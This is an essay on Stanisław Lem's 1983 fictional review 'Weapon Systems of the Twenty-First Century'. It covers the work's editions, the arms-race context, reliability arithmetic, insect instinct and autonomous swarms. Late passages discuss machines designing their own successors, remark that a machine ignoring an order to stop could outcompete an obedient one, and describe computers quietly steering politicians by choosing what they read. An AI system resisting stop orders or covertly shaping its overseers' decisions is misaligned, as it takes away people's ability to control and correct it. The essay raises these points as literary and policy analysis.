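# Stanisław Lem's "Weapon Systems of the Twenty-First Century": a 1983 story of war fought by artificial insects

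## How Lem came to write it, 1964 to 1986

*Weapon Systems of the Twenty-First Century* (1983), by Stanisław Lem, is a short work of fiction written as a review of a book that does not exist. The imaginary book is a three-volume military history published in 2105, which the narrator claims to have read. Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish writer best known for the novel *Solaris* (1961). He had studied medicine, and he wrote treatises on technology and the future as well as more than two dozen books of science fiction. The text, *Weapon Systems* for short, also goes by its second title, "The Upside-Down Evolution".

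In the story, the nuclear powers spend the late twentieth century on missiles, satellites and lasers that grow too complex to rely on and too expensive to buy. Meanwhile, computing elements become as cheap as corn. Engineers stop trying to imitate the human mind and instead copy the nervous systems of insects, which perform complicated tasks without general intelligence. Synsects, or synthetic insects, replace human armies and fight in masses that Lem calls microarmies. Soldiers lose their place first, then officers, and finally weapons designers, a process Lem calls unhumanization. Since the new weapons can pass for dust, rain or disease, nobody can tell whether a drought or a cattle plague is natural or an attack, and the line between war and peace disappears. Near 2100 the great powers reach a new type of agreement. The narrator declines to describe it and says only that humanity has escaped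 one technological trap and stepped into another.

In the terms of present-day military debate, Lem's microarmies are both autonomous weapons and swarms. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A swarm is many machines that coordinate with one another, so that no operator has to steer each one. A weapon can have either property without the other. A missile that picks out its own target ship after launch is autonomous, but it flies alone. A thousand display drones following paths written in advance by a central computer are not a swarm, because no drone reacts to its neighbours.

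### Reviews of books that do not exist

Lem began reviewing imaginary books in *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), a collection of such reviews, and followed it with *Imaginary Magnitude* (1973), a collection of introductions to imaginary books. In 1980 the Polish monthly *Odra* printed "Provocation", his review of an imaginary German treatise on genocide. Lem later wrote that some historians had believed the treatise was real and tried to order it. "Weapon Systems" is one of three late pieces that make up "Lem's Library of the 21st Century". Of the other two, one reviews a set of statistical tables covering everything that happens to humanity in a single minute, and the other argues that humanity owes its place on Earth to the extinction of other animals.

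Lem explained that he used the form because some subjects do not fit into a plot. In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, a written interview with the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay (1986), he said that difficulties with scientific material had driven him towards "highly abbreviated fiction". He also said that his attempt at a modern *Faust* had failed because its protagonist was to be humanity rather than an individual. Lem no longer believed that the handful of people in a novel could represent humanity.

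The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław* argues that while Lem was writing *His Master's Voice* (1968), his doubts about human self-determination nearly dissolved the novel into musings and lectures, and that he responded by moving to shorter pieces on the border between fiction and treatise. This is less flattering than Lem's own account but compatible with it, since in both his ideas had outgrown his characters.

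Weapon Systems has almost no characters and no developed scenes. In about 85 small paperback pages, Lem argues his way through a century and a half, from the 1940s to about 2100. A novelist would need a general who loses his command and an engineer who studies wasps, but a reviewer can report in a sentence that the officers of several countries lost their commands, and move on to the next decade. Kirkus Reviews, in its notice of the English collection *One Human Minute*, remarked that the pieces start out as reviews and soon develop into essays. This one does; after the opening pages, the narrator recounts the invented history and hardly judges it. The drawback is that nobody weighs the author's evidence or disagrees with it, as an ordinary reviewer might, so the reader has only the narrator's word for what the experts of the next century concluded.

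### *The Invincible*

Lem had already written about insect-sized machines nearly twenty years earlier, in his novel *The Invincible* (1964). In it, a heavily armed spaceship, the Invincible, lands on the planet Regis III to look for its sister ship, the Condor, whose crew has died after tiny metal "flies" erased their memories. A single fly is harmless, but under threat the flies gather into huge clouds and generate electromagnetic fields that reduce an adult astronaut to the mental state of an infant. The Invincible's crew tries increasingly heavy weapons without success and prepares to leave.

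A scientist on board hypothesizes that the flies descend from machines that landed on Regis III millions of years ago in a ship from another star system. The ship's living passengers died, but the machines survived, built modified copies of themselves, and fought both the native animals and one another. Hayles, in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, a foreword to the 2020 English edition, explains that the small machines won because they ran on sunlight and needed less of it than larger ones, and because they acted together to beat cleverer rivals. Hayles adds that later research supports Lem's main point. In computer simulations of fish schools and bird flocks, each animal responds only to the four or five nearest to it, by rules that take up a few lines of code, yet the group moves in complicated and useful ways. A member of a swarm can therefore manage with very little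 brain.

Weapon Systems keeps that idea and changes the cause. The flies on Regis III were the unplanned result of a war among machines, whereas in Weapon Systems states build the swarms on purpose. The narrator explains that large weapons are expensive, that anything large is vulnerable to nuclear attack, and that most soldiering has been found to need no intelligence. Budgets and bombs therefore replace the novel's scarce energy as the pressure towards small machines. The change makes the later text much more uncomfortable. Rohan, the navigator in *The Invincible*, can conclude that "not everything everywhere is for us" and go home, but the people in Weapon Systems made the machines themselves and can't escape them by going home.

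The two plots do become alike in one respect late in Weapon Systems, when the machines begin to design their own successors and the microarmies, too, start to develop without people.

### The arms race around 1983

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing the attacker that retaliation would harm them more than the attack could benefit them. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate in force after being attacked. If both sides have that ability, each can destroy the other no matter who attacks first, a condition usually called mutual assured destruction. Lem's narrator explains it through Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who called war a continuation of politics by other means. With atomic weapons, Lem writes, the threat of attack could replace the attack itself.

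The arrangement holds only as long as each side trusts its own weapons to survive. A more accurate missile undermines that trust, and so does a satellite that can blind the other side's satellites, even if its owner considers it defensive. The rival then builds something to restore the balance, and the first side has to respond.

In 1983, the year Lem's text came out, President Reagan's administration planned to put a new heavy missile, the MX, into existing silos. In March Reagan proposed a defence against ballistic missiles, soon nicknamed Star Wars, that would rely partly on weapons in space. The first American Pershing II missiles reached West Germany that November. Strategists also worried publicly that a first strike might cut the command and communications network on which any retaliation depended. All of these have counterparts in the early pages of Weapon Systems, where Lem describes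 hardened silos, killer satellites and command systems so intricate that nobody can test them.

Lem saw no way out of the arms race while the two blocs distrusted each other. He told Csicsery-Ronay that when neither side expects the other to keep its agreements, each does everything it can to avoid being overtaken. He thought the politicians and columnists who argued about Star Wars had missed the simpler point that no stage of technology lasts long enough for anyone to freeze it. He reused the material of "Weapon Systems" in the novel *Peace on Earth*. He named the growing East–West antagonism and Star Wars among the causes of his return to longer fiction, but said this was only his hypothesis.

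### The order of the editions

Lem wrote in Polish, but Polish readers seem to have got the text last. The first edition was a German paperback, translated by Edda Werfel and published by Suhrkamp in Frankfurt. A bookseller's record, Schweitzer Online's *Waffensysteme des 21. Jahrhunderts oder The Upside Down Evolution*, dates the book to 1 October 1983 but lists its copy as a second edition. That is probably a reprint, since *The Upside-down Evolution German Suhrkamp 1983*, an entry on the Lem wiki Lemopedia, has the same ISBN for the 1983 first edition.

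The English and Polish versions followed within weeks of each other, both in collections. Catherine S. Leach translated the English collection, *One human minute*. HathiTrust's library record lists it as a first edition published by Harcourt Brace Jovanovich in 1986, and Kirkus Reviews dates it to 17 February. The Polish collection, *Biblioteka XXI wieku* ("Library of the 21st Century"), came from the Kraków publisher Wydawnictwo Literackie. According to the publisher's note on the last printed page, which Author Wars reproduces, this was a first edition of 100,350 copies and printing finished in March 1986. The University of Warsaw's catalogue also gives 1986.

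Some accounts mention a Polish edition of 1983, but no library, bookseller's or publisher's record supports one. The mistake probably arose because each piece in the Polish book carries its own date, and Weapon Systems is dated 1983, three years before the book was published. Book catalogues cannot rule out a printing in a magazine, which is how "Provocation" first reached Polish readers. But Csicsery-Ronay, who prepared his notes with help from the Austrian critic Franz Rottensteiner, recorded the printing of "Provocation" in *Odra* and mentioned no magazine printing of Weapon Systems.

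The English collection *One Human Minute* translates the three pieces in *Biblioteka XXI wieku*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction still wrongly lists it as a translation of *Prowokacja*, a 1984 Polish collection that contains "Provocation" and "One Human Minute" but not "Weapon Systems". That listing would put the story's Polish publication two years before the recorded date.

Ordinary publishing times can explain the delay in Poland. Lem complained in the interview that an author there had to wait two or three years for an edition, which is consistent with a 1983 text being printed in March 1986. He was also spending time abroad. The other two pieces in the Polish book are dated Berlin 1982 and Berlin, May 1983, and Csicsery-Ronay met him in Vienna in 1985.

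For anyone who wants to test the text as a forecast, the date that counts is October 1983.

### A secret hidden in science fiction

The narrator says that Dr. R.G. lent him several volumes of twenty-first-century military history, took them back shortly before dying, and apparently burned them. The narrator is now the only person alive who knows what was in them, and he fears for his life. The knowledge does him no good if he keeps quiet, but if he writes it down and locks it in a bank vault, somebody may spy on him or break in. So he decides to publish everything as science fiction, where a true revelation will be as hard to see as a diamond on a heap of broken glass.

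The narrator has already run a trial. *His Master's Voice*, a real novel by Lem, contains a doctrine of "indirect economic attrition", in which the richer power wears down the poorer one by forcing it to keep up. The narrator cites the page and line in the English edition. He says that a similar doctrine appeared openly in the United States in 1980, that the West German press called it arming the enemy to death, and that nobody noticed a novel had contained it first. That settled the matter for him, and he could now even confess to the trick in print, because no one takes a printed confession seriously either.

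Lem's joke expressed a real complaint. He told Csicsery-Ronay that Polish critics had treated him for twenty years as an author of adventure stories for the young, and that intelligent people had laughed at his ideas about genetic engineering and computing as fairy tales. When such ideas came true, he got little credit. He said that passages of his treatise *Summa technologiae* (1964) now read like descriptions of the present because no one pays attention to when he wrote them.

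The narrator's assurance that every word is true is part of the fiction, so it is not evidence. Lem's statements outside the story count for more. He called this group of reviews "entirely serious". He also said that his predictions in general had often been wrong about details, but that he had understood the large movements of civilizations rather well. Judging Weapon Systems by that standard would mean setting aside the exact years, the bacterium that grows computer circuits and the finding that 97.8 percent of jobs require no intelligence, and examining the causal claims instead. These are that rising prices and more destructive weapons push armies towards many small, cheap machines, and that insect-like behaviour is enough to fight with.

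The standard is reasonable but also very convenient, because a reader who decides afterwards which parts were details can defend almost any prophecy. It is therefore important to fix the causal claims before comparing them with events. The narrator also says that he talks of locusts and wasps only as a modern traveller might describe cars to Columbus's contemporaries, as carriages without horses. This lets him claim to be right even if the real machines of 2080 look nothing like insects.

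The form also hides how sure Lem was of his forecast. A historian writing in 2105 knows how things turned out, so the story tells it all in the past tense, without probabilities or alternative futures. That confidence is part of the fiction, but Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that he wrote because he did not know what was ahead and wanted to find out a little about it.

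## Why states give up large weapons and human soldiers in Lem's story

In the invented history, armies disappear because of four pressures that build up over about a century, without any government deciding to abolish its army. States give up their existing weapons because those weapons are unreliable and expensive. Artificial instinct lets them manage without soldiers, and strategists conclude from the extinction of the dinosaurs that the replacements have to be very small.

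### A million parts

Lem writes that systems break down more often the more elements they have. His example is a system of a million elements, each of which fails one time in a million, and he concludes that "a breakdown is certain". It isn't. If the elements fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Lem probably mistook the average number of failures, which is exactly one, for a guarantee that at least one element will fail. The chance of at least one failure reaches 99% only at about 4.6 million elements. More importantly, a failed element stops the whole system only if the system can't work without it, and a car, for example, still drives with a dead radio.

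Lem knows this, because he goes on to ask how living bodies cope with the constant failure of their parts. His answer includes self-repair, spare organs and separate control centres. He calls this building reliable systems out of unreliable components, which is almost the title of a set of lectures by the mathematician John von Neumann, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts how von Neumann saw that animal brains compute reliably with noisy parts and guessed that artificial circuits could do the same.

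The simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose three units do the same calculation, each gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, and a voting device passes on any answer that at least two of them share. Exactly two units are wrong 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.0297% of the time, and all three are wrong another 0.0001% of the time. The total is about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the error rate of a single unit.

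This assumes that the voting device never fails. Von Neumann pointed out that a system can be no more reliable than its last component. If the voting device also errs 1% of the time, the total error is about 1.03%, slightly worse than a single unit with no vote. He got around this by carrying every message on a large bundle of lines instead of one, counting the message as a yes if nearly all the lines were active, and adding components at each step that push a mixed bundle back towards all active or all inactive. With components that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3% of the time, but a bundle of 10,000 lines malfunctions less than once in a billion.

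Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors. That was hopeless with vacuum tubes, but he thought it reasonable for parts as small as those of the nervous system. This supports Lem's case better than his own arithmetic does, because getting reliability from numbers requires tiny, cheap parts. But there is a limit to how unreliable those parts can be. Even in the most favourable case, repeated three-way voting eventually does no better than chance if each voting component fails one time in six or more. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

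Lem dismisses voting among many computers as "engineering parliamentarianism". He imagines a long-range spaceship with fifty pilot computers and expects them to run into the contradictions of a democracy. He is wrong about random, independent faults, though voting becomes less reliable when the computers share a flaw. If five computers each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.001% of the time, and adding more computers lowers that rate further.

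The space shuttle Columbia, which Lem mentions, shows he was right that coordination among many computers creates new ways to fail. According to Jenkins's *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle*, four identical computers processed the same information in step and outvoted any one that disagreed. They also ran identical software, so a programming error could have made all four give the same wrong answer. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* names this risk as a reason for loading a fifth computer with independently written software. But a 40-millisecond timing error, which thousands of hours of testing had missed, kept this backup from synchronizing with the other four and stopped the first launch attempt.

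The European rocket Ariane 5 had no such independent backup for its guidance units, and it exploded on its first flight in June 1996. The inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), found that the rocket carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software. Both tried to convert a number that was too large for the space reserved for it. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed within one 72-millisecond cycle. The designers had planned only for random hardware faults, against which a second copy is a sensible defence.

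A shared flaw would make the vote in this example much less reliable. If each of the three units still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a flaw that hits all three together, the error of the vote rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%, and adding units cannot bring it below 0.1%. The same limit applies to a swarm of identical machines. The loss of any one synsect hardly matters, which is an advantage over a missile system with a single command centre. But a million synsects with the same program have the same blind spot, and an enemy who finds it can defeat all of them at once. A swarm therefore needs variety as well as numbers, and Lem's later comparison of his microarmies to ecosystems of many species at least allows for it.

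Lem adds that nobody can test a system for fighting a global nuclear war, because no exercise reproduces the conditions. The space shuttle supports his point. Jenkins reports an estimate that testing every branch of the shuttle's main flight software would have taken 10,000 years, and the shuttle was a far smaller system. Still, some failures blamed on complexity happen because nobody ran the right test. Lions concluded that a ground test with Ariane 5's own flight path would have exposed the fault. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise proposes that many military software accidents come from the way armed forces buy and develop software, and that theories about complex organizations often miss this explanation.

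Its opening example also bears on Lem's point about speed. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Congressional investigators traced the failure to a rounding error in the system's clock. After about 100 hours of continuous running, the clock was off by a third of a second, so the radar looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its actual position. Lem writes that "lightning-fast systems made lightning-fast mistakes", and here a fraction of a second decided the result. But he also says that chance takes over at such speeds, and this error wasn't random, since any Patriot with the same software and running time would have had it.

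Lem even says that the fastest weapons are limited by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the quantum limit on how precisely certain pairs of quantities can be fixed. This is very unlikely to matter at the nanosecond timescale he gives. The energy spread the principle requires is tens of thousands of times smaller than the random heat energy in a circuit at room temperature, so this heat noise would disrupt the electronics long before quantum physics did.

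A more practical danger is that two fast systems react to each other. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, described this on the podcast 80,000 Hours as a possible "flash war", after the flash crashes in which trading programs drive prices down within milliseconds. Exchanges can halt trading in a stock that moves too quickly, but as Foreign Policy (2018) noted, battlefields have no such circuit breakers. This is a reason to distrust large automated weapons but not to prefer tiny ones, because two swarms that meet without human supervision can escalate just as fast as two missile defence systems.

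### The price of aircraft

Lem writes that a First World War aeroplane cost about as much as a good car, and a comparable Second World War plane cost as much as thirty cars. By the end of the century, an interceptor or stealth bomber costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and experts expect aircraft to cost a billion each by 2000. At that rate, each superpower will be able to afford only 20 to 25 new planes over the next eighty years. In *Peace on Earth*, Lem changed this to 18 to 22 planes in seventy years.

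Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive and former Under Secretary of the Army, made nearly the same joke at about the same time. In *Augustine's Laws*, a book of satirical rules about the defence business, he wrote that the price of a tactical aircraft had quadrupled every ten years since the early days of aviation, while the defence budget had grown much more slowly. If both trends continued, the whole US defence budget would buy one aircraft in 2054, and the Air Force and the Navy would share it.

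If the price of a plane grows at Augustine's rate, quadrupling every decade, and the yearly budget stays fixed, a country can only ever buy seven to eight times as many planes as it buys in the first year. Lem's total of 20 to 25 planes therefore implies about three in the first year, or $3 billion at his price of a billion each. The United States spent several times that on military aircraft every year. A budget of $20 billion a year would buy about 150 planes in total, more than Lem's figure but still far too few for a superpower.

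Actual prices rose more slowly than the trend. A P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War, cost about $51,000 in 1945. Quadrupling that every ten years gives about $1.7 billion for a fighter in 2020, when the US Air Force was paying roughly $80 million for an F-35A, about one-twentieth of the forecast. One reason is that the United States and its allies ordered thousands of F-35s and could spread the costs. But much of the expense comes after purchase. In 2024, government auditors estimated that operating and maintaining the American F-35s over their lifetime would cost about $1.6 trillion.

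The B-2 stealth bomber comes much closer to what Lem described. The Air Force planned to buy 132 and ended up with 21, at about $2.1 billion each including development. Cost and the end of the Cold War both reduced the order, and the smaller order then raised the price per plane because development costs were spread over fewer aircraft. A state can avoid this by buying more of a cheaper design. The Air Force is attempting to do so with the later B-21 bomber, planning to buy at least 100 at roughly $700 million each in 2022 dollars, excluding development.

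Lem also complains that expensive weapons are out of date before they reach the troops. To keep up, planners would have to work a quarter of a century ahead, which he calls impossible. The F-22 fighter took about that long. The Air Force set out the need for it in 1981, and the first squadron became operational in December 2005, fourteen years after its intended opponent, the Soviet Union, had ceased to exist. The aircraft worked very well, but the Air Force received 187 of the 750 it had once planned to buy.

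Lem's argument is weakest where it moves from these prices to the end of human armies. He says that unhumanization begins where the rising cost of heavy weapons crosses the falling cost of artificial intelligence. But a bomber and a computing element are different goods, and the point where their prices cross has no military meaning. A state choosing between one large machine and many small ones has to compare how much destruction or reconnaissance each option provides for the same money, which depends on range, payload and the enemy's defences as well as on computing. Cheap computing has also gone into expensive aircraft. To explain the end of human armies, Lem needs a reason to think that the cheap machines could do the soldiers' work.

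Lem also gives a social reason for replacing soldiers: young men in rich countries no longer want to die for their country. In *Peace on Earth*, this reluctance grows in direct proportion to the standard of living. It may explain the change better than the price curves do, because it gives governments a motive to replace soldiers even where machines cost more.

### The wasp and the cricket

In Lem's story, experts realize in 2040 that 97.8 percent of jobs, both manual and office work, require a command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise rather than intelligence. Insects have all four. Lem's evidence is a hunting wasp of the family Sphecidae. She paralyses a cricket with her sting, digs a burrow, leaves the cricket at the entrance while she checks inside for damp and ants, drags it in, lays an egg on it and flies off to start again. Lem suggests that a nervous system as small as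 the wasp's might be enough to drive a truck to a distant city or guide a missile across a continent. Engineers should therefore have copied instinct, which is simpler than intelligence and very reliable.

The wasp was an awkward animal for Lem to choose, because philosophers and computer scientists already used it as their stock example of stupidity. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved the cricket a short distance away while the wasp was inspecting her burrow. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He did this forty times, and each time she repeated the inspection, which Lem calls care, instead of taking the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour, after the wasp genus *Sphex*, and Daniel Dennett used the story in his work on free will.

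In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer compared the anecdote with the original observations and found that retellings had left some of them out. Fabre had met wasps in another colony that stopped after two or three repetitions and took the cricket in. Later experiments, the last published in 1985, also gave mixed results. Some of these wasps do repeat the routine endlessly, but Keijzer criticized cognitive scientists for telling the story as if all of them did.

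Even with Keijzer's correction about the wasp, Lem's soldier has a problem. In nature hardly anyone moves the cricket, so a wasp loses little by having no answer to the trick, but an enemy in war will look for such a trick and repeat it for as long as it works. A routine that evolved against crickets and ants doesn't show how a fixed routine would do against an opponent who studies it. Lem could reply that the designers would keep revising the instincts, but then the system would still need intelligence, in the designers if not in the soldiers.

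Programmed behaviour does have the advantage of being more predictable than that of today's trained systems. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, points out that engineers can in principle fully specify what older rule-based defences such as Patriot will do, whereas machine-learning systems behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those they were trained in. The preprogrammed instinct in Lem's story is of the older, rule-based kind.

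Lem also argues that intelligence can make a soldier worse, because an intelligent being wants to live, while a bee will die to defend its hive. This confuses intelligence with the drive to survive. Insects flee from danger too, and Lem later describes a cockroach whose sensitive hairs let it escape an enemy in the dark. A worker bee will die for the hive because she normally leaves no offspring and the colony passes on her genes. The army needs a machine without a drive to survive, and its builders could make it as intelligent as they liked.

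The philosopher Zebrowski (2021) makes a better case against copying the human mind. *Artificial Instinct* argues that Lem's robot stories show that human-like AI would have human flaws, because many of those flaws come from the way human minds work. But Zebrowski also draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who found that people with certain brain injuries reason fluently and still can't decide. One of his patients spent most of half an hour weighing two dates for an appointment. If good decisions depend on emotion and on older, instinct-like systems, then instinct and intelligence are harder to separate than Lem makes them out to be.

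Engineers began to build something like artificial instinct three years after Lem's text came out, although he had expected it in the middle of the next century. In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed building robots without the central model of the world that most robots then relied on. His robots ran several layers of simple behaviours at once. One layer might avoid obstacles, another might make the robot wander, and a higher layer could override a lower one. Genghis, a six-legged robot of about a kilogram that Brooks described in 1989, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat, using 57 small control units and no overall plan. The same year Brooks and Anita Flynn suggested exploring planets with many small, cheap robots instead of one large one, so that losing a few would not end the mission.

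Genghis supports Lem's claim that simple rules can produce capable movement. It gives much weaker support to his claim about soldiers, because a robot that follows any warm body cannot tell whose body it is. Brooks also drew the opposite lesson from the history of life. Lem writes that instinct appeared almost a billion years before intelligence, "clear proof that it is easier to produce". Brooks noted that evolution took billions of years to get to insects and only a few hundred million more to get from insects to people. He concluded that moving and sensing in a changing world are hard, and that reasoning is fairly easy once they exist. Brooks's argument is stronger, because the order in which two abilities appeared shows that one may depend on the other, but the time each took is a better, though rough, guide to difficulty. If Brooks is right, a mechanical wasp would be a much more ambitious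 project than Lem thought.

### What survived the asteroid

The last cause explains why Lem's new soldiers are tiny. Lem writes that sixty-five million years ago, a meteorite ten kilometres across filled the air with dust and stopped photosynthesis for at least four months. The dinosaurs died, but at least 700,000 of about 750,000 insect species survived, and ants, termites and bees were almost unharmed. He derives a law from this: the more destructive a force is, the smaller a system must be to survive it. Soldiers must therefore be the size of insects to survive atomic weapons.

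Later evidence has supported Lem's claim of an impact. When he wrote, nobody had identified the crater, and he supposed that it lay under the ocean or had vanished between continental plates. Geologists have since found it at Chicxulub in Mexico and date the impact to 66.0 million years ago. But Lem greatly underestimated the impact's energy when he compared it with the world's nuclear stockpiles. His figure for the mass, at a typical impact speed of 20 kilometres per second, gives an energy of about 170 million megatons of TNT, roughly ten thousand times that of the combined nuclear arsenals of the early 1980s.

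Insects suffered more in the end-Cretaceous extinction than Lem thought. They leave few fossils, so researchers count the kinds of damage that feeding insects left on fossil leaves. In North Dakota the variety of this damage fell by about 42% across the end-Cretaceous boundary, according to *Novel Insect Leaf-Mining after the End-Cretaceous Extinction*, and it stayed low for most of the next ten million years. This is not a count of species, and *Insect Leaf-Chewing Damage Tracks Herbivore Richness in Modern and Ancient Forests* notes that the western United States has the only well-dated record of this sort, so the worldwide loss is unknown. Conrad Labandeira and Jack Sepkoski's 1993 count of fossil insect families shows no comparable collapse, which supports Lem, but no such evidence supports his figure of 700,000 surviving species. Insects also suffered substantial losses in earlier crises,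 according to *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic*.

Size also explains less of the extinction than Lem's law requires. In North Dakota, insects that depended on a particular host plant suffered the worst losses. At sea, more than 90% of the species of planktonic foraminifera, single-celled organisms mostly smaller than a millimetre, died out, while crocodiles survived. Lem himself explains that the dinosaurs starved when the food chain collapsed. Large animals need a lot of food and breed slowly, so a long famine hits them hard. This explanation doesn't apply to tanks, which need no food and which a nuclear explosion destroys by blast and heat.

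Small machines are more vulnerable to heat than large ones. The heat an object absorbs grows with its surface area, but the amount of material that has to warm up grows with its volume. If two machines have the same shape and material, and one is a thousandth as long as the other, the same brief flash will raise the shorter one's temperature roughly a thousand times as much. Lem's synsects survive because they dig themselves in at the first warning, and a larger machine in a deep enough shelter would survive too.

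A beetle species can survive the death of nearly all its members if a few live to breed, but a commander who lost the same share of his force would have lost the battle, unless the machines could multiply on the spot. Weapons production does eventually move to the battlefield in Lem's history, but the first synsects come from ordinary factories, so the comparison with a species fails for them.

Lem's argument for dispersal still holds. A one-megaton bomb wrecks buildings over about 150 square kilometres, so destroying a force spread over a hundred times that area would take about a hundred bombs. Lem sees that the same weight of metal can become one tank or a million small machines, but a human being can't be divided this way. Small size helps because it makes dispersal affordable. A large weapon can also survive a nuclear attack by hiding. The American Ohio-class submarine, which entered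 service in 1981, is 170 metres long and survives because an enemy can't find it. Lem himself mentions this earlier, when he lists the shields and swords of the arms race and describes the ocean as the atomic submarine's shield.

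## Armies of artificial insects, and war that cannot be told from natural disaster

In Lem's invented history, tiny, cheap, mindless machines replace human soldiers. They include ceramic crustaceans, titanium worms and wasp-like flying machines that are aircraft, pilot and missile in one. A single synsect, or artificial insect, achieves almost nothing, so synsects fight as a microarmy, just as bees survive in a colony but would die alone.

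### Locusts and self-assembling machines

A nuclear explosion would cut the links between weapons and their commanders, so a microarmy has to fight without orders. Lem describes two ways it can do so. Under the principle of autonomy, the army advances like a cloud of locusts, and every synsect follows built-in behaviour. If an atomic bomb tears a hole in the cloud, the hole fills again. Under telotropism, the elements set out separately, approach from many directions and join into one war machine at the target. In the story, even an atomic bomb can travel this way, as a cloud that looks like fog or dust.

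The locusts stay dispersed throughout the attack, but a telotropic army loses the protection of dispersal when it assembles near its target, where the defender will be watching. Its elements also have to find one another and take the right places under fire, and Lem never explains how. In *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), a Robohub review of the novel that reuses these machines, the roboticist Robin Murphy likes the idea but notes that Lem dismisses the limits of power and communication.

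Energy is a serious problem for the synsects that control the weather. Some produce fog by absorbing heat from the air. Cooling one cubic kilometre of air by five degrees means removing about six trillion joules, as much heat as 18,000 tonnes of ice absorb when melting. Producing a fog bank 100 metres deep over a city of 100 square kilometres would mean removing ten times as much heat. Even if the synsects could absorb ten times as much heat per kilogram as melting ice, they would have to weigh 18,000 tonnes in total, and a swarm that heavy is unlikely to be mistaken for dust.

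Lem considers telling friend from foe the greatest problem of unhuman warfare. Twentieth-century aircraft had to answer a radio challenge with a password or come under attack. His weapon-makers instead copy immune systems, in which antibodies recognize an intruder by the shape of its molecules, without consulting a headquarters. But immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and some germs escape them by carrying molecules that resemble the host's. Lem's weapons also imitate pollen, gnats and drops of water. A designer who can imitate a gnat can presumably imitate an enemy synsect too, so both sides could use the same skill to get weapons past each other's defences.

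People design and build the first microarmies. Later, "construction battalions" of tiny machines design new soldiers, test them in combat and send them to mass production. Individual soldiers keep getting simpler, while the army as a whole becomes as complicated as an ecosystem. Lem treats this shift to machine design as the completion of unhumanization and moves on, but it should worry the states that own the machines, because combat tests favour designs that survive and destroy. Unless somebody adds a test for obedience, a machine that ignores an order to stop will do at least as well as one that obeys.

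### Officers out of work

Human soldiers leave the battlefield first, because some microweapons kill everything alive within seconds. Sergeants and generals then have nothing to command. According to Lem, a university senate would not be wise enough even to inspect such an army. States keep people in the top posts for a while, until computers outdo the best field marshals.

Officers in several countries resist, and some join the terrorist underground. Governments crush them with miniature police modelled on a cockroach that Lem says an American neuroentomologist described in 1981. Lem probably meant Jeffrey Camhi, whose article on the cockroach's escape system appeared in *Scientific American* in December 1980. Fine hairs at the insect's rear detect the puff of air from an attacker, and the cockroach begins to turn away within about a twentieth of a second. The machine police have similar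 hairs, which they use to spy on rebel headquarters from cracks in the wallpaper.

Lem treats this as a joke on people who love parades, but he passes over a more serious consequence. A government that wants to fire on its own citizens needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and sometimes they refuse, but a government with the minipolice no longer needs their cooperation.

Politicians lose their power more gently. They already rely on expert advisers, who contradict one another, so they bring in computers to help. They believe they are drawing their own conclusions, but the computers have selected and processed all the information they reason from. The parties then dismiss the advisers as unnecessary middlemen. Each party campaigns on having the best computer, and a winning party sometimes makes its computer a minister without portfolio. If two computers disagree, the government officially decides,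 but in practice a third computer does. Programmers hold the pivotal positions, and their loyalty oath doesn't help much.

This is one of the more convincing parts of the text, because whoever chooses what a minister reads has much of the minister's power, so the machines need neither ambition nor a coup. But Lem supports it badly. The "concrete example" he promises is the rivalry of the American army, navy and air force, which hide their weapons and codes from one another. That shows a government that doesn't know its own strength, and the same thing would happen without computers.

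Spies therefore target the computing centres instead of politicians. A state that suspects an attack then has to rely on analysis by computers that the suspected attacker may have infiltrated.

### War is peace

In Lem's story, acid rain dissolves roads, power lines and factory roofs, and nobody can determine whether pollution or sabotage caused it. Cattle fall ill. A hurricane ravages a coast, perhaps by chance, perhaps because an invisible swarm diverted the air over the ocean. Every country suffers, which some people take as a sign that the causes are natural and others as a sign that all the states are secretly attacking one another. Catching a saboteur doesn't settle the matter, because the saboteurs are synsects, artificial insects that can't be interrogated. Some governments also stage "natural" disasters on their own territory that look artificial enough for their citizens to blame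 the enemy.

American officials had discussed similar methods two decades before Lem wrote. In September 1962, a group overseeing covert operations against Cuba considered biological agents that would ruin crops and appear to be of natural origin, WFDD reported in 2017, when the government released a memo of the meeting. The National Security Council's *Minutes of Meeting of the Special Group (Augmented) on Operation MONGOOSE* (1962) record that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had "no worries" about sabotage that could pass for a natural disaster, while General Marshall Carter of the CIA feared disastrous results if anyone traced such an operation to the United States. It is not known whether any such operation went ahead. Earlier that year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also proposed staging attacks on American targets and blaming Cuba, but the Kennedy administration did not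 carry out the plan.

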